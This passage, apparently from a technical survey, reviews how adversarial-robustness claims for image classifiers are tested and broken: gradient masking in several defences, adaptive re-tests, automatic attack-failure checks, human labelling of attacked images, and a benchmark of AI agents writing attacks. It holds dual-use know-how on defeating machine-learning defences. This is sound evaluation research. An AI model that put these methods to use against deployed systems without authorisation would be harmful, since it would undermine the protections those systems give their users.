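Suppose the mean is 0.2 and ασ is 0.1. The filter turns every value from 0.1 to 0.3 into 0.2 and lets 0.31 through unchanged. An attacker who raises a value from 0.25 to 0.31 therefore raises the filter's output from 0.2 to 0.31. But the gradient at 0.25 is zero, so it gives AutoAttack's gradient-based components no indication that a larger change would affect the output. Square doesn't use the gradient, but it is too weak on robust models to compensate for the weakened gradient-based components.

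Amini and colleagues knew that the filter blocks gradients near the mean, where values are most common. This would have interfered with training, so they added the filter afterwards. They then searched for the filter width that gave the highest measured robustness without reducing clean accuracy. Such a search can select the width that best hides adversarial examples from the attack, because measured robustness rises whether the examples are hidden or removed.

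When BPDA provided a usable gradient, APGD reduced the larger model's accuracy from 75.28% to 73.10%. The filter's apparent gain of 157 images out of 10,000 became a loss of 61, and on the other model a gain of 101 became a loss of 213. All these accuracies are upper bounds, so they don't prove that the filter makes a network less robust, but they leave no evidence that it helps. Amini and colleagues also reported records on CIFAR-100, on ImageNet and for ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10, but those figures also came from AutoAttack and are open to the same doubt.

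The neural-ODE defence replaces the last part of a network with an ordinary differential equation (ODE), which describes how the network's internal values change over an artificial time. In *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2021) trained the equation to have stable resting points. Values that start near a resting point should move towards it, so an image and a slightly altered copy should end at the same point.

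A one-variable equation with two stable resting points shows how this can hide adversarial examples:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x - x^3$$

Any positive start moves towards 1 and any negative start towards −1, so if the sign of the final value decides the class, the decision boundary is at 0. By time 5, starts of 0.3 and 0.5 have reached 0.9998 and 0.9999. The slope of the final value against the start is only about 0.002 at 0.3, but lowering the start by just over 0.3 would still change the class. The equation flattens the output on each side of the boundary without moving the boundary.

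Something similar probably happened in the full defence. The re-test avoided the ODE by running APGD on the base model and testing the resulting images on the defended model. Together with AutoAttack, this reduced the defended model's accuracy to 64.20%, more than two points below the base model's own robust accuracy. Of the 10,000 images, 708 had withstood all four parts of AutoAttack but not the attacks transferred from the base model. The transfer worked well because the two models share most of their network.

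The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. A slight change to the image can alter which outputs are kept, making the logits jump. Tramèr and colleagues changed an image gradually in a random direction and found several such jumps before any value had moved by 0.001, about a quarter of one pixel level. Between jumps the loss was nearly flat. A PGD step of two pixel levels therefore passes over many jumps, but the gradient reflects only the flat stretch where the step began.

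AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of RobustBench's version of this defence to 18.50%. A further run of APGD on cross-entropy and 30 restarts of Square reduced it to 7.40%. AutoAttack had run Square only once, and on a loss surface this erratic, each new random search can find errors that earlier ones missed.

Even 7.40% may be too high. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a different k-winners-take-all model, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with a reported accuracy of 50.0% at 8/255. At each of 100 steps, they averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image, which smooths out the jumps. This attack reduced accuracy to 0.16%. Adversarial training without k-winners-take-all would have given a far more robust model.

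RobustBench flags an AutoAttack result as potentially unreliable if the model's accuracy is lower under the Square attack than under the gradient-based attacks. It flags the neural-ODE and k-winners-take-all entries, but neither MeanSparse entry. A model can therefore mask gradients enough to gain a point or two of measured robust accuracy without triggering the flag.

### Re-testing thirteen defences

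Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences, selecting them for the variety of their ideas rather than at random. They showed that every one was less robust than claimed. Nearly all the original papers had included adaptive attacks, so including such a test is weak evidence that a defence works.

These are the results on CIFAR-10 for which they give accuracy before and after the re-test:

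| Defence | How it works | Original figure | After re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | keeps only the largest outputs of each layer | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | combines votes from many two-way classifiers | 57% | 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | trains several models to give varied predictions | 48% | 0% |
| Mixup inference with adversarial training | averages predictions over blends with other images | 57% | 43.9% |
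| Asymmetrical training, classifier with detectors | rejects images that a detector for the predicted class finds unusual | 30% | 11% |
| Asymmetrical training, detectors alone | predicts the class whose detector responds most | 55% | 37% |

The ensemble-diversity defence showed no sign of gradient masking, but its original evaluation stopped the attack too early, after ten small steps at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%, running 250 steps reduced it to 10%, and repeating the attack three times reduced it to 7%. The boundary-following attack described earlier then fooled the model on the remaining images.

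The original adaptive attack on mixup inference generated several adversarial examples separately and averaged them. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the gradient over many random blends at every step, so their attack accounted for the defence's randomness. Under this attack, the defence kept 43.9% accuracy, close to the 42.5% of the underlying adversarially trained model, which suggests that nearly all its real robustness came from adversarial training.

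The asymmetrical defence has one detector per class, and its designers tested it with an attack that tried to fool all the detectors at once. An attacker needs to fool only the detector for the class the model predicts. A multi-target attack that targeted each wrong class together with its own detector did much better than the designers' attack.

Some of the thirteen defences try to detect attacked images rather than classify them correctly. One adds random noise to an image and rejects it if the logits change unusually. Standard attacks are easy to catch this way because they produce images that are either very close to a decision boundary or classified with abnormal confidence. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for a perturbation that gave the attacked image the same logits as an ordinary image from another class. The paper that introduced the defence had reported detecting 71.4% of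 attacks at 8/255. The logit-matching attack lowered this to 17%, and averaging over the noise lowered it to zero.

No single attack would have broken all thirteen defences. Tramèr and colleagues argue that for any given attack, someone can design a fragile defence that stops it, so passing an old test, even an old adaptive one, is only a basic check. AutoAttack had been run on four of the thirteen, and on two of those it succeeded only partially, while the tailored attacks succeeded completely. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) still describes poor evaluations as a frequent obstacle to progress on robustness.

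### Checking whether an attack worked properly

In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) developed six automatic checks for the common ways an attack can fail. Most of the checks examine the steps of the attack's search as well as its result.

| Failure | What triggers the check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unusable gradient | The gradient is zero or its computation gives an error | BPDA |
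| Unstable loss | The loss varies by 10% or more on average at 100 random points very near the image | Average the gradient |
| Discarded success | The search found an adversarial example but returned a later image that fails | Keep the best image |
| Unfinished search | The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | More or larger steps |
| Wrong model attacked | The image fools a simplified copy but not the real defence | Include the whole defence in the attack |
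| Search stuck | The attack fails even without a perturbation budget | Change the loss |

PGD in four popular attack libraries had a programming fault that made it return the last image of the search even when an earlier one had fooled the model. AutoAttack has a related problem in transfer tests. If it can't fool the substitute model, it returns the unaltered image, even though the altered one might have fooled the real defence.

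Pintor and colleagues used the checks to repair the tests of seven defences, with 100 images for each. The table compares robust accuracy in the original test, under APGD with each of two losses, and after the repairs.

| Defence | Original | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
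| Random image transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Noise-based detector | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Detector with an extra "reject" class | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

Attacks using the cross-entropy loss fail completely against defensive distillation because of the vanishing gradient described earlier, but attacks using the DLR loss succeed. Against the noise-based detector, DLR mostly fails and cross-entropy works. An evaluator who chose the wrong loss would have reported robust accuracy of 99% for the distilled model or 68% for the detector, when both have almost none.

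The checks can't establish that a model is robust, since a better attack may succeed even when none of them triggers. They can also trigger on models whose published figures are probably accurate. Pintor and colleagues ran APGD without a perturbation budget on six other robust models. It failed on some images for every model, so they called all six evaluations unreliable. RobustBench lists the papers behind five of these models, and the best-known accuracy for each of their entries is at most 0.06 points below AutoAttack's. An attack that gets stuck far from the original image may still work well within 8/255 of it. The sixth model is more suspect, because it kept 90% accuracy at the normal budget and the unlimited attack failed on all ten images tried.

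### Why plain adversarial training has held up

Pintor and colleagues included an adversarially trained network for comparison. It triggered none of the six checks and kept 48% accuracy. Published figures for such models have changed little. Mądry and colleagues measured 45.8% accuracy under twenty-step PGD in 2017, and the best attacks since then have left about 44%.

On RobustBench, 16 of the 99 entries have a best-known accuracy below their AutoAttack result. For eleven of these, mentioned earlier, an extra multi-target attack made almost no difference. The other five are the four in the earlier table and MixedNUTS, which combines the outputs of two classifiers and whose accuracy fell by 0.37 points. All five add an unusual component or combine several models. The two figures agree for the remaining 83 entries, but this is weaker evidence because they would also agree if nobody had submitted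 a stronger attack.

Plain adversarial training changes a network's weights but adds no rounding, randomness or filter that would block gradients, so the loss remains a continuous function of the image. Gowal and colleagues found that adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models are close to linear near a test image, so the gradient there predicts well how the loss changes over much of the 8/255 budget.

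Adversarial training doesn't guarantee usable gradients. A network can lower its training loss either by becoming robust or by distorting its gradients so that the training attack fails. The latter is easy when the attack takes only one step, and Mądry and colleagues' network trained on FGSM images had no resistance to PGD. It is harder when the attack takes several steps from a random start.

Adding a defence to adversarial training can make a model less robust. If the added defence prevents the training attack from finding adversarial examples, the network never learns to resist them. Tramèr and colleagues found this with k-winners-take-all and with a defence that randomly deletes pixels and reconstructs the image.

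### Attacks written by AI agents

Adaptive attacks take expert work, which limits how many defences researchers can re-test. *AutoAdvExBench* measures whether AI agents can do this work. Its first version contains 51 implementations of defences from 46 research papers, plus 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within the perturbation budget, 8/255 for CIFAR-10. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on these images falls below half its clean accuracy.

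The final version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reports that the strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the course exercises and 37% of the real defences. Claude Opus 4 by itself broke 79% and 30%. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real defences. These scores are for models available by mid-2025, so current agents can probably break more.

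In the first version of the benchmark, an earlier agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in a standard form and obtained gradients for 22. A single FGSM step worked on 13, and the full attack broke 11. Most failures therefore came before the agent had a usable gradient. Some had nothing to do with robustness. For example, no agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions missing from that version.

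The benchmark's threshold detects only large failures. Mądry and colleagues' model keeps just over half its clean accuracy under AutoAttack, so it would count as unbroken by a margin of 47 images out of 10,000. MeanSparse would also count as unbroken, even though a better attack erased its entire gain. *Claudini* (2026) proposes agent-designed attacks as the minimum test for any new defence, although its experiments covered only language models.

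## Tests on people and changes that norms do not describe

Researchers who compute an attack success rate assume that a perturbation within the budget doesn't change the image's true label. If an attack makes a horse look like a deer to people too, a model that labels it a deer is arguably correct, but its answer still counts as an error.

### People's answers on attacked images

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) checked how often this happens with their own model, the WideResNet-94-16 that has 73.71% robust accuracy on RobustBench. Three members of the research team labelled the 2,629 test images that the model got wrong under AutoAttack. They labelled them on a web page in batches of 100, at their own pace, and marked their confidence in each answer as low or high. Afterwards they labelled the clean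 versions. GPT-4, a language model from 2023 that accepts images, labelled the attacked images as a fourth participant.

The three people labeled an average of about 1,675 attacked images correctly, or 64%, and GPT-4 labeled 44% correctly. The human average was 25% lower than on the clean versions, and each person's accuracy fell by at least 21%. If people labeled the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%.

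The attack added about 550 to 650 of the roughly 954 human errors, or about 6% of the test set. People made about 400 errors on the clean versions if "25% lower" is a proportion, or about 300 if it is a difference in percentage points. The 2,629 images include 632 that the model misclassified before any attack, and some of those are probably hard for anyone.

Bartoldson and colleagues called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four participants labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were not. For 39% of the invalid images, most participants gave the same wrong answer as the model. The other invalid images showed no clear object. So about 28% of the model's recorded failures were on images that people couldn't reliably label either, and the other 72% were real model errors.

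Leaving out the invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy to 7,371 out of 9,273, or 79.49%. This correction may be too generous. AutoAttack does nothing to keep an image readable, so some of the 727 excluded images may have another change within 8/255 that fools the model but not people. The model's accuracy against readable changes is between 73.71%, if all of them do, and about 81%, if none do.

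The attack behind the 90.46% figure was aimed at a network, so, as Bartoldson and colleagues note, the figure isn't the robust accuracy of human vision. An attack aimed at people might fool them more often. The test also included only three people, all of whom worked on the study.

Later evidence that people can be fooled within 8/255 is more anecdotal. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, describes showing a lecture audience two attacked images from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Given a short list of classes, most people labelled the attacked image of a house as a road and that of the sea as a mountain, as the model did. Fort picked the two images and helped to design the defence under attack, so the demonstration shows that such images exist but not that they are common.

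The same note describes how an attack can accidentally exceed the budget. An earlier attack on this defence ran up to 20 rounds, and each round applied the 8/255 limit relative to the previous round's output instead of the original image, so the total change could reach 160/255. That attack reduced accuracy to nearly zero, while Fort's preliminary test within the proper limit left it above 20%.

### The projected ceiling

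Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated how far more computation could raise robust accuracy. They trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted this formula to the loss under attack:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.23}} + E$$

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and B and E depend on how closely the synthetic images match real ones. As N and D grow without limit, the first two terms vanish and the loss falls to E. A second fit converts loss to accuracy:

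$$\text{accuracy} \approx 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$$

For perfect synthetic images, E is 0.48, which gives an accuracy ceiling of 89.8%. For one of the best image generators used in the paper, E is 0.56 and the ceiling is about 84%. An alternative formula in the paper gives an E of 0.52 for perfect images and a ceiling of 87%. All these accuracies are for a 40-step PGD attack, which tends to leave accuracy about one point higher than AutoAttack does.

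Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 recent graphics processors. The leading model took a little over 10²¹, so the projection extends about a billionfold beyond the largest training run, and the ceiling is very uncertain. Bartoldson and colleagues point out that the ceiling is close to the 90.46% from the human test. The agreement is suggestive, but it may be partly luck, since the alternative formula gives a ceiling three points lower.

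Both results imply that 100% robust accuracy at 8/255 is the wrong goal. A model with that score would have to output "horse" for pictures that people take for deer. A sensible target is probably around 90%. The leading model is more than 16 points below that, so most of its gap to 100% is still worth closing.

Models can also be too stable, keeping the same answer after large, visible changes that make an object unrecognizable to people. Borji (2026) searched for such changes in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*. On CIFAR-10, the model kept its original answer on every image, while the accuracy of a separate classifier, used as a stand-in for people, fell to about 49%. A pilot test with five people supported the result. Adversarial training did nothing to prevent this failure, and robust accuracy can't reveal it because models score higher by keeping their answers.

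### Is 8/255 the right size?

One argument for 8/255 is that images from different classes are much farther apart than that. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, found the nearest training image of a different class for every CIFAR-10 image. The smallest ℓ∞ distance was 0.212 (54/255) between two training images and 0.220 (56/255) between a test image and a training image.

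Suppose a classifier gives each input the label of the nearest training image. If an attacker moves a training image by less than 27/255, by the triangle inequality it is still more than 27/255 from every training image of another class, so its label can't change. A classifier can therefore be both accurate and robust on these images, even at three times the usual budget.

This proof doesn't provide a useful classifier for new photographs because it assumes that every possible image in each class is known. Yang and colleagues say their measurements on a finite dataset don't guarantee perfect accuracy on new images. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) found that class separation was also a poor guide to training. On CIFAR-10, the best overall accuracy came from training with changes less than a fifth as large as the separation would suggest.

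The ℓ∞ distance between two photographs is also a poor measure of how similar they look, because it depends only on the single value that differs most. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) uses ℓ2 distances between classes for this reason, noting that the ℓ∞ distance is nearly always close to 1. An altered frog image can look like a deer without being close to any deer photograph in the dataset. The human test found some changes that mislead people. Yang and colleagues' result doesn't exclude such changes, because it only rules out contradictory labels within the budget for the images in CIFAR-10.

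Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, argue for larger perturbation budgets because a visible change can fool a model without misleading people. They describe changes of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 as imperceptible. At 16/255, some attacked images keep their apparent class and others begin to look like another class. At 32/255, many look like another class, so robustness at that size has little practical value. They base these categories on example images, not on a test with participants. Their description of 8/255 seems to conflict with the later human test. However, that test used a much more robust model, and attacks on more robust models tend to mislead people more.

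Simply training with a larger budget works badly. The table gives accuracies for two training methods. GAMA is a gradient-based attack, and Square is the gradient-free attack from AutoAttack.

| Training method and budget | Clean | AutoAttack, 8/255 | GAMA, 16/255 | Square, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, 8/255 | 81.12% | 48.58% | 15.77% | 26.47% |
| PGD training, 16/255 | 64.93% | 46.21% | 26.73% | 32.25% |
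| TRADES, 8/255 | 80.53% | 49.42% | 19.27% | 27.82% |
| TRADES, 16/255 | 75.30% | 35.12% | 10.10% | 18.87% |

With PGD training, the larger budget raises accuracy under GAMA at 16/255 by 11 points but lowers clean accuracy by 16 points. With TRADES, it makes every figure worse. Addepalli and colleagues attribute the loss of clean accuracy to contradictory training, in which the model has to label images "frog" even though they partly look like deer. Their own method trains normally up to 12/255. Beyond that, it alternates between attacks that must keep the image perceptually similar, for which the model's prediction should stay the same, and unrestricted attacks, for which the prediction may move partway toward the other class.

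They evaluate robustness at 16/255 with gradient-free attacks, which don't usually change the class an image appears to belong to. But these attacks are weaker. In the first row of the table, accuracy is almost 11 points higher under Square than under GAMA. Only a test on people could show how much of that difference comes from GAMA changing the class that people see in the images.

### Why attacks on robust models resemble the other class

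Attacks on an ordinary network usually look like faint noise, while attacks on a robust one often add recognizable parts of the other class. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) shows ships that a robust CIFAR-10 network classifies as cars after an attack adds wheel-like shapes to them. One ship, altered by an ℓ2 distance of 1.12, could pass for a car at first glance. This distance is more than twice the leaderboard's ℓ2 budget, but spread evenly over the image, it would change each color value by only about 5/255.

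This happens because adversarial training discourages a network from using patterns that a small change can reverse. Suppose a faint texture averages +1 level in ships and −1 in cars, while a large shape averages +30 and −30. An attacker with a budget of 8 levels can turn the texture's +1 into −7, so a network that relies on the texture will fail, but the attacker can only reduce the shape's +30 to +22. An ordinary network uses both patterns because both predict the class, but a robust network has to rely mainly on the shape.

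To raise the "car" logit of a robust network, an attack has to add car-like shapes to the image, which people notice too. A targeted attack adds shapes typical of the chosen class, and an untargeted one usually adds those of whichever class is easiest to reach. The larger the perturbation budget, the more the image resembles that class. Crawford and colleagues' targeted attack reached almost every target at a budget of 32/255, but many of those successes may be images that people would also assign to the target class.

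Robust networks still classify images differently from people. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* starts from random noise and changes it until a network is more than 90% confident in a chosen class. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the resulting images vary in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. The range of images is narrower for more robust networks. But even the most robust of the 18 networks tested confidently assign vast numbers of images to classes where people wouldn't put them, and the generated images make sense to people for only a few classes.

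Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, compared the answers of robust ImageNet models with those of 60 people. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which a pair of robust models classified differently, and asked participants to choose between the two answers. Each of the four models used in these pairs agreed with people about half the time. The average had to be half because each choice matched exactly one model in the pair, but none of the four did noticeably better than the others. A fairer comparison comes from 17 other robust models that were not used to make the pictures. These agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

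Reznik and colleagues also describe a 2020 study by Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte that used MNIST and CIFAR-10 models. When a robust model and an ordinary one classified an image differently, people's judgments tended to match the robust model's. When two robust models classified an image differently, people often couldn't recognize anything in it. Adversarial training seems to bring models closer to human vision, but a large gap remains.

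### Corruptions, rotations and visible edits

Many changes that preserve an image's meaning are far outside any norm budget. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues give the example of moving a picture by one pixel in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). If a dark roof at level 30 meets a bright sky at level 220, the shift changes values along the edge by 190 levels, more than twenty times the usual budget of 8. Rotating a CIFAR-10 image by five degrees moves the middle of each side by about 1.4 pixels, with a similar effect. A certificate for 8/255 therefore does not cover small shifts or rotations.

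RobustBench has a separate leaderboard for common corruptions such as noise and blur. It uses CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted copy of the test set, and averages accuracy over types and severities of corruption without searching for the worst one. In 2021, Croce and colleagues found that the models in their collection with higher robust accuracy also tended to do better on corrupted images. Models trained against ℓ2 changes showed especially clear gains over ordinary training. More robust models also tended to be more accurate on two sets of new images, CIFAR-10.1 and CINIC-10. Some of this relation probably reflects clean accuracy, which often rises along with robust accuracy.

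Models trained against ℓ∞ attacks were worse than ordinary ones at flagging images from outside the ten classes, and most were underconfident. Croce and colleagues warn that a good score on their benchmark doesn't guarantee safety in real use.

Visible edits can easily defeat robust models. Gilmer and colleagues reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model, then the most robust known for that dataset, to 0% by changing only background pixels, which left the digit readable. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also worked, after a median of six tries. People cope much better with such edits. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, six people labelled photographs from ten ImageNet classes, each covered by geometric patterns that had fooled models. They averaged over 93% accuracy at every difficulty level.

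### What real attackers need

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system in which an attacker would need an altered input that people can't distinguish from the original, and found no convincing case. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture to evade automatic detection, because viewers will tolerate the cropping. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over. Spammers and malware writers don't have to start from a given example.

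An attacker may succeed without altering any images, by submitting ordinary ones until the model gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. Adversarial training usually makes it easier by lowering clean accuracy. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that papers should either describe a realistic attacker or justify small perturbations on grounds other than security.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed in part, arguing that the number of errors on ordinary images isn't the only concern because attackers benefit most from errors that are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. Goodfellow also argued that small-perturbation research can be useful basic science. Goodfellow and others had introduced the norm-bounded test as an easily scored toy problem, hoping its solutions would carry over to other problems. Gilmer and colleagues replied that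 the solutions so far had not.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position*, a paper mostly about language models, that resistance to norm-bounded changes is necessary but not sufficient for robustness. They value the test because it allows numerical comparison, and add that even this toy problem remains largely unsolved. A precise limit also makes claims testable. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* argues that without a stated threat model, a robustness claim often can't be refuted, or can be refuted trivially.

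The minimum-requirement argument is sound for changes that preserve the image's meaning, because a model that must withstand all such changes must also withstand the small ones. The argument fails for the few percent of images on which a change of 8/255 also misleads people. The strongest remaining objection is practical, since a system whose attackers can crop, cover or replace the image may gain little from resistance to 8/255 and will make more errors on unaltered images.

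### The cost in clean accuracy

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, measured this cost by comparing the clean accuracy of models on RobustBench with that of ordinarily trained ones. These are the results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Robust models | Compared with | Mean loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 98 | best ordinary model (99.50%) | 12.01 points |
| 96 with a matched architecture | same or similar architecture | 7.59 points |
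| 41 with an exact match | same architecture | 7.92 points |
| Ten most robust | best ordinary model (99.50%) | 5.85 points |

The 12-point average overstates how much adversarial training itself lowers clean accuracy, because the best ordinary model also has a stronger design. The average also includes the small five-layer network built for proofs, which is almost 55 points below the best ordinary model. The matched comparison is fairer, but more than half of its matches are approximate. For example, Bunzel compares WideResNet-70-16 models with an ordinary WideResNet-40-8, because no one had published the clean accuracy of an ordinarily trained WideResNet-70-16. The ordinary models' accuracies also come from different papers with different training recipes.

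For the leading model, with 93.68% clean accuracy, the loss is 5.8 points against the best ordinary model but only 1.1 points against the ordinary network on RobustBench, which has 94.78%. Whether that is worth paying depends on how often attacks occur. If an ordinary model fails on every attacked image and the robust one keeps 73.71% accuracy on them, the robust model makes fewer errors overall once the share of attacked images exceeds

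$$\frac{\text{loss of clean accuracy}}{\text{loss of clean accuracy} + 73.71}$$

This is 7.3% of images for the larger loss and 1.5% for the smaller one. Both figures apply only if all errors are equally serious and attackers stay within 8/255. If attackers use visible edits that work equally well against both models, the robust model has no advantage to offset its lower clean accuracy.
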